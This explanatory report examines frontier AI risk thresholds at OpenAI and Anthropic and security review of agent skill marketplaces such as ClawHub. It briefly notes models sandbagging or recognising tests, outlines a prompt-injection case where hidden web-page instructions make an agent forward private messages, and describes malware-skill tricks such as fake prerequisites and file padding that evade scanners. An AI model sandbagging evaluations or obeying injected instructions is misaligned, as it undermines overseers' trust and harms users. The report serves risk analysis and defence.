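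OpenAI sets its Critical level higher than Anthropic's threshold. One of its two definitions is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In Anthropic's example, that pace would mean 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. The two companies could therefore observe the same pace of research and disagree about whether AI had crossed the threshold.

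### How a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold

The decision starts with a threat model, a written account of who might cause severe harm, by what route, and what the AI model would contribute. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves these accounts. The threat model determines what to test. If the feared attacker is a novice with a basic science degree, an AI model's score on questions that professors find hard may be a poor measure of the risk.

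The developer then runs capability evaluations, tests that stand in for the dangerous task. OpenAI uses tests that it can repeat for frequent releases, and occasionally runs deeper studies to check that those tests are still valid. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, because a predefined test can miss a new risk or raise an alarm too early. This change gives its staff more room for judgement but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic has kept to its own threshold.

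Test results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning how hard testers try to bring out a model's full abilities. A model that fails on one attempt might succeed if testers let it try twenty times and keep the best answer (called best-of-N), prompt it to reason step by step, or give it a code editor and a search tool. Weak elicitation therefore underestimates what an attacker could easily get the model to do.

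Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting", according to its public policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. It had also finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it reported that the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months so that testers would not have to rush. Its 2024 policy required elicitation that matched the effort expected of potential adversaries. The current version no longer contains that requirement, though Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk.

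A model may also do worse in a test than it could, either deliberately or because it recognises the test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging. If OpenAI finds that a model can sandbag and tends to, it plans either to overcome this with better elicitation or to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do.

No test score is decisive, so people make the final judgement. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. Anthropic publishes its reasoning every three to six months. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a chain of eight claims with verdicts such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat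 likely to be mitigated". One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Few outsiders have a say in these decisions. Anthropic requires an external review only when a report both covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important, although its trust can ask for one at any time. According to the newsletter article on version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, that company also still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

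At OpenAI, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and under version 2 of the framework OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, its own plan includes classifiers that block dangerous answers, with exemptions for trusted users. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, but it does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. It reasons that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones could set the pace.

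OpenAI's model Astra went through these steps in about a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After collecting more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also described stronger safeguards for its release. The August announcement shows how cautious wording works in practice, because OpenAI acted before it had confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

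### Tools, scaffolds and listings in the three frameworks

A model with no tools can't attack a server or run a laboratory instrument, so anyone setting a capability threshold has to assume something about what the model is connected to. OpenAI's Critical levels include such assumptions. The biological level includes a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then completes the work without a person, and one form of the cyber level refers to a "tool-augmented model". When OpenAI designated Astra, it said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

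OpenAI also requires its testers to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could get out of the model. They should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Besides models, the framework covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier and significant new features that make an earlier assessment out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

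In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind similarly committed to giving models appropriate scaffolding during tests, so that the results would also reflect the systems people were likely to build with them.

Anthropic's current policy has no rule about scaffolds or tools in testing. Its thresholds refer to "AI systems", which could include a model with tools, and its staff may well test that way. The industry-wide recommendations cover harm that people cause through a developer's "product surfaces", which could reasonably include Claude with a connector attached. The only passage that deals directly with outside software recommends central controls on third-party applications to prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

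None of the thresholds in the three frameworks refers to third-party listings, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists opening a marketplace as a reason to test again. OpenAI's rule could arguably cover a directory of thousands of plugins as a significant new feature of ChatGPT, but OpenAI would then have to assess only ChatGPT as a whole, not each plugin or the same plugin running on another company's model.

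OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, includes a section on allocating responsibility for risk management. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for the new one.

### One measurement of uplift

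The thresholds for novices depend on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one that ran between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

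The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The main outcome was how many people in each group completed the core sequence of tasks.

Only four people (5.2%) in the AI group finished, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. A gap that small could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

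Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI help lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

Small differences per task matter because a real project succeeds only if many steps do. Suppose a project has three difficult, independent steps and AI help multiplies the chance of success equally at each. An uplift of 1.4 per step becomes 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, for the whole project. At the ends of the interval, the result would be 0.4 or 18. The trial found no such gain in completed sequences, but with nine finishers in total it could hardly have detected one.

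Even a precise result would not settle whether a model's help counts as catastrophic, because OpenAI asks whether the help is "meaningful" and Anthropic whether a model can "significantly help", and neither gives a number. Someone could argue that a ratio of 1.4 is modest, or that a 40% increase in the success rate of people trying to make a pathogen would be alarming.

The participants used AI models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The participants also did the physical work themselves, so the trial offers little evidence about agents connected to laboratory equipment. No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. To assess current models, developers have to rely mainly on computer-based tests and expert opinion. The trial gives a reason for caution about both, because a model's strong performance on biology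 questions doesn't guarantee that a novice using it will succeed in the laboratory.

### Which thresholds current models have reached

OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic has no equivalent designation.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached its first threshold for biology and chemistry, CB-1, but not its second, CB-2. By that assessment, a model that customers can use today could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known biological or chemical weapons if its safeguards did not stop it. An agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 depends on those safeguards to prevent this, whatever marketplace listings its user installs.

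The AI research threshold has changed most recently. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Though that figure is informal, its contrast with 1.9 illustrates a warning in Anthropic's policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

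An estimate of 1.9 is just below the doubling that Anthropic's threshold requires, and the interval extends above and below that threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing to the US securities regulator ahead of its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

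A day earlier, Anthropic had reached a different conclusion about its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

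Anthropic has also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wants to meet a higher standard of safety and security first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that any incident prompted the delay.

The AI research threshold matters least for marketplaces. METR traced the acceleration to unreleased models that Anthropic's own staff use, and no listing can give a customer access to those. The biological and cyber thresholds matter more because outside developers can connect GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to tools.

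## Malicious, harmful-purpose and capability-adding listings

Marketplace listings give models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 new tools and instructions, and a listing can be dangerous in three ways.

A malicious listing attacks the person who installs it. For example, a skill might promise to tidy up invoices but also copy the user's passwords to a stranger's server. A harmful-purpose listing does what its description says, which is to help harm other people. *HarmfulSkillBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that offered to launch phishing campaigns, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. A capability-adding listing has a legitimate purpose but lets an agent do something dangerous that it could not do before.

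Jiang and colleagues distinguish malicious skills from harmful ones by whom they harm. A malicious skill lets its author attack the user, while a harmful skill lets its user attack third parties, such as people whose personal data the agent collects. Jiang and colleagues call a skill harmful if its intended use violates established AI usage policies. Capability-adding listings could also harm third parties, but they fall outside that definition because their intended use is legitimate.

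A reviewer could find the danger in a malicious or harmful-purpose listing by examining the listing alone. The invoice skill contains the code that steals passwords, and the phishing skill has its purpose in its description. A capability-adding listing looks harmless whoever installs it, and it becomes dangerous only in combination with a particular model and user, such as a model that knows a lot about pathogens, has lost its safeguards, and is working for someone who wants to release one.

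Some listings harm the installer only in combination. An agent might have one legitimate tool for reading web pages and another for sending email. A web page with hidden instructions could then make the agent forward the user's private messages. A review of either tool alone would miss the risk. This kind of attack is a security problem for the installer, though, and is usually far from catastrophic.

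### Four hard cases

A skill that claims to trade cryptocurrency but steals the login details for the user's exchange account is malicious, and a reviewer could in principle see this from the listing. But an honest trading tool also needs the user's credentials and sends them over the network, so the two skills might differ only in the address that receives them. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, the attack can be in the code, in the instructions that the agent follows, or in the description, where it can make agents select the skill more often.

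Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A skill for this work might contain commands for guessing passwords and trying out known flaws, and a criminal could use the same commands unchanged. Anthropic's usage policy allows security testing only if the system's owner has authorised it, and a reviewer can't see whether they have. So it makes sense to call the skill harmful-purpose only if its text targets people who haven't agreed, for instance by telling the agent to hide from the system's owner.

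If the text contains nothing like that, the remaining question is whether the skill adds a capability, which depends on the model. OpenAI already rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so a list of well-known commands would probably add little to it. A weaker model might gain more from the skill and still be far less dangerous than Astra.

A contract laboratory runs experiments or makes materials for paying customers. Through a connector, an agent could send it a design for a protein or a piece of DNA and collect the results. Nearly all the connector's users would probably be researchers with ordinary projects. It is still relevant to catastrophic capability, because a model would need a connection like this to reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology by doing all the work through connected tools. The danger also depends on the laboratory, whose staff may check orders and refuse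 suspicious ones.

A general web browser tool could take an agent to the same laboratory's order page, and to almost everything else online. If every listing that could form one step towards a catastrophe counted as capability-adding, browsers and email would both count. It is more useful to ask what a listing would let an agent do that it couldn't do before. A second browser would add almost nothing to ChatGPT agent, which has been able to browse the web since July 2025, but a browser would add a great deal to an agent that could previously read only a company's internal files.

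This comparison also weakens the case against the laboratory connector. If an agent with a browser can already fill in the laboratory's order form, the connector may only make ordering faster and more reliable. That could still matter for a project that needs many rounds of design and testing, but someone would have to measure the difference with a real agent.

### The laboratory connector under the published rules

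Suppose the laboratory itself publishes the connector and describes it honestly. The connector has three tools, which quote a price, submit a design and return results. The table applies the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic to it. The outcomes are inferences from the wording of the rules, because neither company appears to have published a decision on a connector like this.

| Subject of the rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
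|---|---|---|
| Weapons and other prohibited uses | Passes, because its purpose is ordinary research | Passes, for the same reason |
| Prohibited goods | Passes; the list does not mention pathogens or laboratory services | No separate list |
| Payment | Could fail, depending on what the laboratory sells | Could fail if a tool makes the payment |
| Control of the service | Passes; an outsider's unofficial connector would fail | Passes; the laboratory controls its own server |
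| Personal data | Passes unless orders include patients' health records | Passes if the tools collect only what an order needs |
| Tool descriptions | Passes if they match what the tools do | Passes if they match what the tools do |
| Labels on tools | Must mark an order as destructive if it is irreversible | Must mark a tool that modifies data as destructive |
| Test account | Required, with sample data | Required, with sample data |
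| Physical equipment | No specific rule | Safety controls in some cases |
| Reason for closer review | An embedded web page | High usefulness to Claude users |

The bans on weapons work are the rules closest to the catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Anthropic's do. OpenAI's guidelines and Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* also bar listings that help others break the usage policies. Reviewers presumably apply this rule according to a listing's purpose. Read literally, it could exclude any connector that even one customer might misuse, and the companies would then have to exclude browsers and email too.

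The payment rules are more likely to stop the connector. OpenAI lets plugins sell only physical goods, so the laboratory could sell a tube of DNA through a plugin, but probably not a protein test that delivers its results as a spreadsheet. Customers could still sign in to an existing paid account and use what it includes. Anthropic's ban on financial transactions would probably exclude a tool that charged a customer's card.

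The laboratory could avoid both problems by taking payment on its own website. A person would then have to approve the cost, but nobody would have to look at the design.

The labels on tools have a similar limit. OpenAI treats irreversible transactions as destructive, and orders for laboratory work would often be irreversible. Under Anthropic's *Review criteria*, Claude would ask the user to confirm an order marked as destructive. That would help a researcher whose agent is about to order the wrong protein, but it wouldn't stop a user who wants to place a dangerous order.

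Anthropic's rules for physical equipment are newer. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced them on 8 October, and they took effect on 12 November. They would apply if the laboratory's instruments acted on Claude's output without human approval and handled hazardous chemical or biological materials at levels that could cause injury. The rules would then require human supervision and independent operating limits.

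Anthropic's physical-equipment rules exempt plans and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out, so the rules would not apply if laboratory staff checked each order. The rules suit their apparent purpose of preventing accidents around the machines. But equipment can run safely while making something that would be dangerous outside the laboratory, and the rules don't require anyone to ask what a design is for.

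OpenAI requires human review of automated "high-stakes actions" in sensitive areas, including medicine, critical infrastructure and product safety components. Laboratory work is not on the list, but the list begins with "such as", so a reviewer could reasonably extend it.

OpenAI might review the connector more closely if it embedded its order form in ChatGPT, and Anthropic might do so if Claude users found it very useful. Neither company has published a rule that triggers closer review based on what an agent could make with a connector, or a listing rule that requires laboratories to screen orders or check who their customers are.

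### How many skills have a harmful purpose

*HarmfulSkillBench* (April 2026) counts harmful-purpose listings on a large scale. Jiang and colleagues collected 98,440 skills published up to 18 March from two registries, ClawHub and Skills.Rest. Skills.Rest is a community directory that mostly links to skills hosted on GitHub.

To decide what counted as harmful, the researchers combined the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI into 21 categories. Fourteen are prohibited uses, including cyberattack, fraud and weapons development. The other seven are high-risk uses, mostly in professional fields such as medicine, law and finance, where AI may help if a qualified person reviews its work and people know that AI was involved. A skill in these fields counts as harmful if it gives advice without those safeguards.

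Nobody could read so many skills by hand, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4-Mini, to score them:

1. They gave the model a table of the categories, along with the skill's name, description and section headings. The model did not see the full instructions or any code.
2. The model returned a risk score between 0 and 1 for each category that it thought the skill violated.
3. They ran the model three times on each skill and averaged the scores in each category.
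4. They took the highest category average as the skill's overall score, and counted the skill as harmful if the score was above 0.60.

| | ClawHub | Skills.Rest | Both registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills collected | 26,629 | 71,811 | 98,440 |
| Judged harmful | 2,355 | 2,503 | 4,858 |
| Share judged harmful | 8.84% | 3.49% | 4.93% |
| Harmful: prohibited uses | 1,607 | 1,568 | 3,175 |
| Harmful: high-risk uses | 748 | 935 | 1,683 |

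To check the scoring, two people labelled 500 skills by hand, this time reading the full instruction files. They agreed on 93.2% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Of the skills in this sample that scored above 0.60, they labelled 74% harmful. These made up 92% of all the skills they labelled harmful.

If the 74% held for all 4,858 skills, about 3,600 would be harmful, or 3.7% of the total. This estimate is rough because the sample took equal numbers from each score band, regardless of how many skills were in each. The 92% was measured only on skills that scored at least 0.50. A skill with a bland description and harmful instructions could have scored much lower, and nobody checked those. The true number could be higher or lower than the study's count.

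ClawHub's rate of harmful skills was about two and a half times that of Skills.Rest, although both registries say that they screen skills for security problems. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from differences in the registries' structure, sources and publication process, but they did not test this. The median harmful skill on ClawHub had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills. The mean was lower for harmful skills, at 648 against 832, because a few of the other skills were extremely popular.

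Cyberattack was the largest category, with 1,134 skills, or about 1.2% of everything the researchers collected. It was followed by privacy violation with 962, fraud with 926, financial advice with 865 and platform abuse, such as creating fake accounts in bulk, with 732. Weapons development had 24, or about one in 4,100 of the skills collected. Attacks on critical infrastructure had ten, and violence and hate had five. About a quarter of the harmful skills belonged to more than one category.

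### What the harmful skills contain

Many of the skills in the 4.93% have nothing to do with catastrophic harm. One ClawHub skill that makes the agent irritable and has it swear scored 0.94 for harmful content. Another computes APACHE IV, a score that predicts intensive care patients' risk of death. Jiang and colleagues describe the skill as professionally written and clinically grounded but count it as harmful because it doesn't require a clinician to review the result. A toolkit that helps teachers plan lessons and develop grading criteria scored 0.71.

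The cyberattack examples are more serious. One skill covers cracking and guessing passwords, with step-by-step commands for tools such as hashcat and John the Ripper. Another, which scored 0.99, automates SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a website's database. Criminals could do damage with either, but security testers use the same techniques, and the language model had only a name, a description and some headings to tell the two uses apart.

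These techniques are also old. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity involves automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and a skill that packages well-known commands is weak evidence that an agent could do that. The researchers scored each skill's purpose and did not measure how much better an agent would attack with the skill installed, so the 1,134 skills may include some that would help a strong model considerably.

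The weapons skill that Jiang and colleagues describe in detail is a design for a low-cost guided rocket and launcher, made from consumer electronics and 3D-printed parts. Such a rocket could kill someone, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The researchers later needed ten weapons skills for a set of 200 for testing models. They took one from the registries and wrote the other nine, because they found skills in this category rare. They don't explain why they left out the other 23 that the language model had labelled. Some may have been near-duplicates or false alarms.

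They also found too few real skills for critical infrastructure, so they again used one and wrote nine. Their example from that category tracks military targets, combines intercepted intelligence and plans strike logistics. Its subject is much closer to mass violence than anything else they describe, though it would be of limited use to someone without weapons or intelligence.

On this evidence, skills that openly serve a harmful purpose are common, but those that openly serve a catastrophic one are rare. The study cannot show how common capability-adding skills are, because a skill for a legitimate laboratory task would have received a low score however much it helped a model.

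### What listing reviews do about each kind

Marketplace operators design their reviews mainly to catch malicious listings. Malware scans, bans on hidden instructions, limits on data collection and identity checks protect the person who installs a listing. These checks work imperfectly even for this purpose. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detection methods on 9,740 skills from 13 public sources. Existing scanners kept false alarms down largely by missing malicious skills. Classifiers trained for the study instead flagged many harmless skills from unfamiliar sources.

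One reason for the difficulty is that honest skills can look dangerous. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) reports that skills that run code or send data over the network were disproportionately likely to carry a risk label on ClawHub. Many of the publishers with the most flagged skills were companies not acting maliciously. Hu and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict these labels from what an author submits. The best was right 72.6% of the time on a test set where guessing would have been right half the time. Its accuracy rose by 0.22 percentage points, or about five skills in the test set, when they removed the skills' summaries. They take this as a sign that some risky skills have harmless-looking summaries, but a gain that small could easily be chance.

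OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft forbid harmful-purpose listings, at least for the harms in their policies, and can enforce the ban by reading the text. OpenClaw bans some kinds of harmful-purpose listings. None of the four publishes a test of how much a listing would help someone do harm, but a reviewer doesn't need one to reject a skill that advertises phishing. However, Jiang and colleagues say that the two registries they studied scan for security problems and don't assess whether a skill's stated function complies with usage policies. Some of the harmful skills disappeared after Jiang and colleagues reported them. The researchers' method used three short runs of a small model per skill, which suggests that a first check for harmful purposes could take little compute. Its precision was 74%, so a person would still have to review what it flagged.

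The published reviews don't address capability-adding listings. Reviewers look for an honest description, clean code and a lawful purpose, and the laboratory connector has all three. A reviewer could test for an added capability by running an agent with and without the connector, but only if they know which model will use it. Anthropic knows this for its own directory, while Google Cloud's reviewers may not know it for the agents they list.

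## Why marketplaces check for malware, data misuse and prohibited content

None of the six marketplace operators appears to have explained publicly why it doesn't test listings for catastrophic capabilities. OpenClaw has said the most about its reasoning, because attackers targeted its registry early. Its announcements, moderation guide and content rules explain why it looks for malware and abuse, but not why it doesn't test for these capabilities.

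Explaining the omission therefore relies partly on inference. Five explanations are plausible: malicious listings harm the marketplace's own customers, such attacks have already happened, scanning is cheap, the rules are based on those of older software stores, and the law puts duties about catastrophic risk on model developers.

### The victims are the marketplace's customers

When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it said a malicious skill could leak sensitive information, run unauthorised commands, send messages in the user's name, or download further code. Each of these would first harm the person who installed the skill. OpenClaw's moderation guide likewise says that reports, holds and bans help protect users. Protecting users is therefore a documented reason for ClawHub's checks.

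Marketplaces probably also have a commercial reason to check for harms to their own users, though this is an inference. Someone who loses their savings to a fake trading skill knows where the skill came from and can complain or leave, but someone who falls ill because a stranger used a laboratory connector to make a pathogen has probably never dealt with the marketplace. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on neither the buyer nor the seller.

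OpenClaw also bans skills that hurt outsiders, so concern for customers can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier version of its content rules, from May 2026, OpenClaw wrote that "we care most about end-to-end abuse workflows", meaning skills built to evade defences, scam people or invade their privacy.

ClawHub has enforced this too. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, describe a browser-automation skill that openly promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawHub classed it as malicious, although the person installing it was not the direct victim. Koc and colleagues compare this to Microsoft's handling of "potentially unwanted applications", which Microsoft flags but keeps separate from malware.

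ClawHub's rules protect outsiders mostly from spam, fake reviews, stalking and other internet abuse that operators had seen many times before AI agents existed.

### Attacks on installers have already happened

The first wave of attacks came soon after OpenClaw became popular. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The skills were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media.

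Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes the main campaign. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company, worked with his own OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and checked every finding himself. They identified 341 malicious skills, of which 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. A typical attack went like this:

1. The user installs a skill with a plausible name, such as "youtube-summarize-pro", and professional-looking documentation.
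2. A "Prerequisites" section tells the user that the skill needs a helper program.
3. On Windows, the user downloads a ZIP file and opens it with a password printed in the instructions. Antivirus software can't look inside a password-protected file.
4. On a Mac, the user pastes a command into the terminal. Part of the command is encoded, which hides the fact that it fetches a script from the attackers' server.
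5. On the Mac, the script downloads and runs Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies passwords, browser data, personal files and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Ordinary antivirus tools were poorly suited to detecting these skills. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines one called "Yahoo Finance". No antivirus engine flagged it, because the package contained almost no code. Its instructions directed the user to malware hosted elsewhere. By then, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from the account that published it and judged them all malicious.

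At the time, ClawHub did no automatic scanning, according to *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance for software developers. Anyone with an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account could publish. The security company Palo Alto Networks reports that the February findings prompted ClawHub to add VirusTotal and its own automated review, ClawScan. This explanation has the best support of the five because outsiders documented both the attacks and the marketplace's response.

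The new checks did not stop everything. Between February and May 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for financial traders, and installed password-stealing software through the same fake-prerequisite trick. ClawHub's audit had passed one and had no verdict on the other.
- One put its malicious command at the start of a README file and followed it with 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. VirusTotal rated it clean.
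- One made agents answer financial questions with referral links that earned its publisher commission. It fetched the product list from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation.
- One had agents pool cryptocurrency to buy a token that its operator planned to buy first at the lowest price. Outside buyers could then mistake the agents' purchases for real demand.

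OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. The last two are closer to fraud than to malware, and the token scheme was designed to take money from people who had never installed the skill.

Attacks continued through the year. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had been downloaded 1.7 million times. The attackers had cloned existing skills and added code for stealing credentials later. Download counts can be inflated, so the number of victims may be much lower. In November, researchers at AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories containing malware from a campaign called TrojanPony, which copied popular skills for Claude Code. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, one of the infected skills was still in a public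 directory, where three automated security services had each passed it.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable case in which a marketplace listing contributed to harm on a catastrophic scale. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes the closest recent incident, summarising research by the security company Acronis. An operator had connected more than ten AI models to tools for scanning and breaking into computer systems, and reusable instructions carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. The targets included emergency services and government systems in Taiwan. The instructions sound much like skills, but the summary doesn't mention a marketplace as their source.

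This difference in experience probably explains much of the difference in rules. Marketplace operators are reacting to hundreds of malicious listings, while developers write frontier frameworks mainly for harms that have not yet happened. A lack of incidents helps explain what a small moderation team works on first, but it is weak evidence that a rare and very severe harm is unlikely.

### What the published counts of malicious skills measure

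Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from well under 1% to about 17%. Three more sources give figures for early 2026. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* covers the first week of February. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports the security company Snyk's audit of skills from ClawHub and a second directory, skills.sh. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, judged ClawHub skills against a list of security risks for language models.

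| Source | Skills examined | Number reported | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | Not stated | More than 230 | Skills found on ClawHub and GitHub in six days |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Malicious skills that a researcher confirmed, nearly all from one campaign |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 (about 8%) | Malicious skills after the registry had grown |
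| Bitdefender | Not stated | About 17% | Skills showing malicious behaviour in one week, including many clones |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | Malicious skills that people confirmed by hand |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) | Skills with at least one critical finding from an automated scanner |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) | Skills judged likely to be malicious |
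| OWASP, citing Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Confirmed malicious skills across several marketplaces |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | Skills that ClawHub's automated review classed as malicious |
| Help Net Security, on Acronis | Not stated | More than 575 | Malicious OpenClaw skills posing as utilities |

Clones account for some of the spread. Bitdefender traced 199 malicious skills to one user, and OWASP attributes 1,184 to 12 accounts. A registry with hundreds of malicious skills might therefore have only a dozen attackers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues removed duplicate versions of the same skill but counted a skill again if an attacker republished it under another name.

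Timing also matters. Bitdefender sampled ClawHub at the height of the first campaign, while Koc and colleagues took their snapshot on 31 May, after months of scanning and removals. Their snapshot also included only the latest public versions.

The Snyk audit's count of malicious skills depends heavily on human confirmation. A scanner flagged 534 skills for critical problems, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download, and people then confirmed 76 malicious skills. Another 1,467 skills had at least one less severe problem, such as careless handling of passwords. *Context Matters*, a later study of 238,180 skills by Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), cites an earlier Snyk post with a title that described those 1,467 as "Malicious Payloads".

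Most of the companies in the table sell security products, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers. The rates below 1% are probably a better guide than Bitdefender's 17% for someone browsing ClawHub after the first wave, although Unit 42's five skills show that ClawHub's automated verdicts miss some attacks.

### Scanning is cheap, but the scanners disagree

By early February 2026, people were publishing several hundred new skills a day, according to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which was too many for reviewers to read by hand. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to check skills against the software projects they came from, at about $0.0097 per skill. They estimated that this would fall to $0.0021 if the model's provider reused text it had already processed. At the higher price, checking as many skills as ClawHub had in late May would cost about $650.

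Measuring uplift is far more expensive. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave an imprecise result, and a marketplace couldn't run a study like that for every listing.

No operator appears to have given cost as its reason for not testing capability. Koc and colleagues come closest to saying this. They write that running a skill in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and watching what the agent does gives the most accurate signal of risk, but that this is resource-intensive and hard to do for a whole registry. They meant security risk, but it seems reasonable to extend the point to uplift tests, which also involve running the agent.

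Cheap scans have a serious weakness, which is that different scanners flag different skills. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 skills:

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, checked for known malware and links to disreputable sites | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) |
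| SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | The skill's instructions and the powers it asks for, partly by language model | 32,856 (48.7%) |

More than half of the skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 468 (0.69%) were flagged by all three. For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues calculated the share of skills flagged by either scanner that were flagged by both. Static analysis and SkillSpector had the highest share, 10.4%, with 3,511 skills flagged by both out of 33,779 flagged by at least one.

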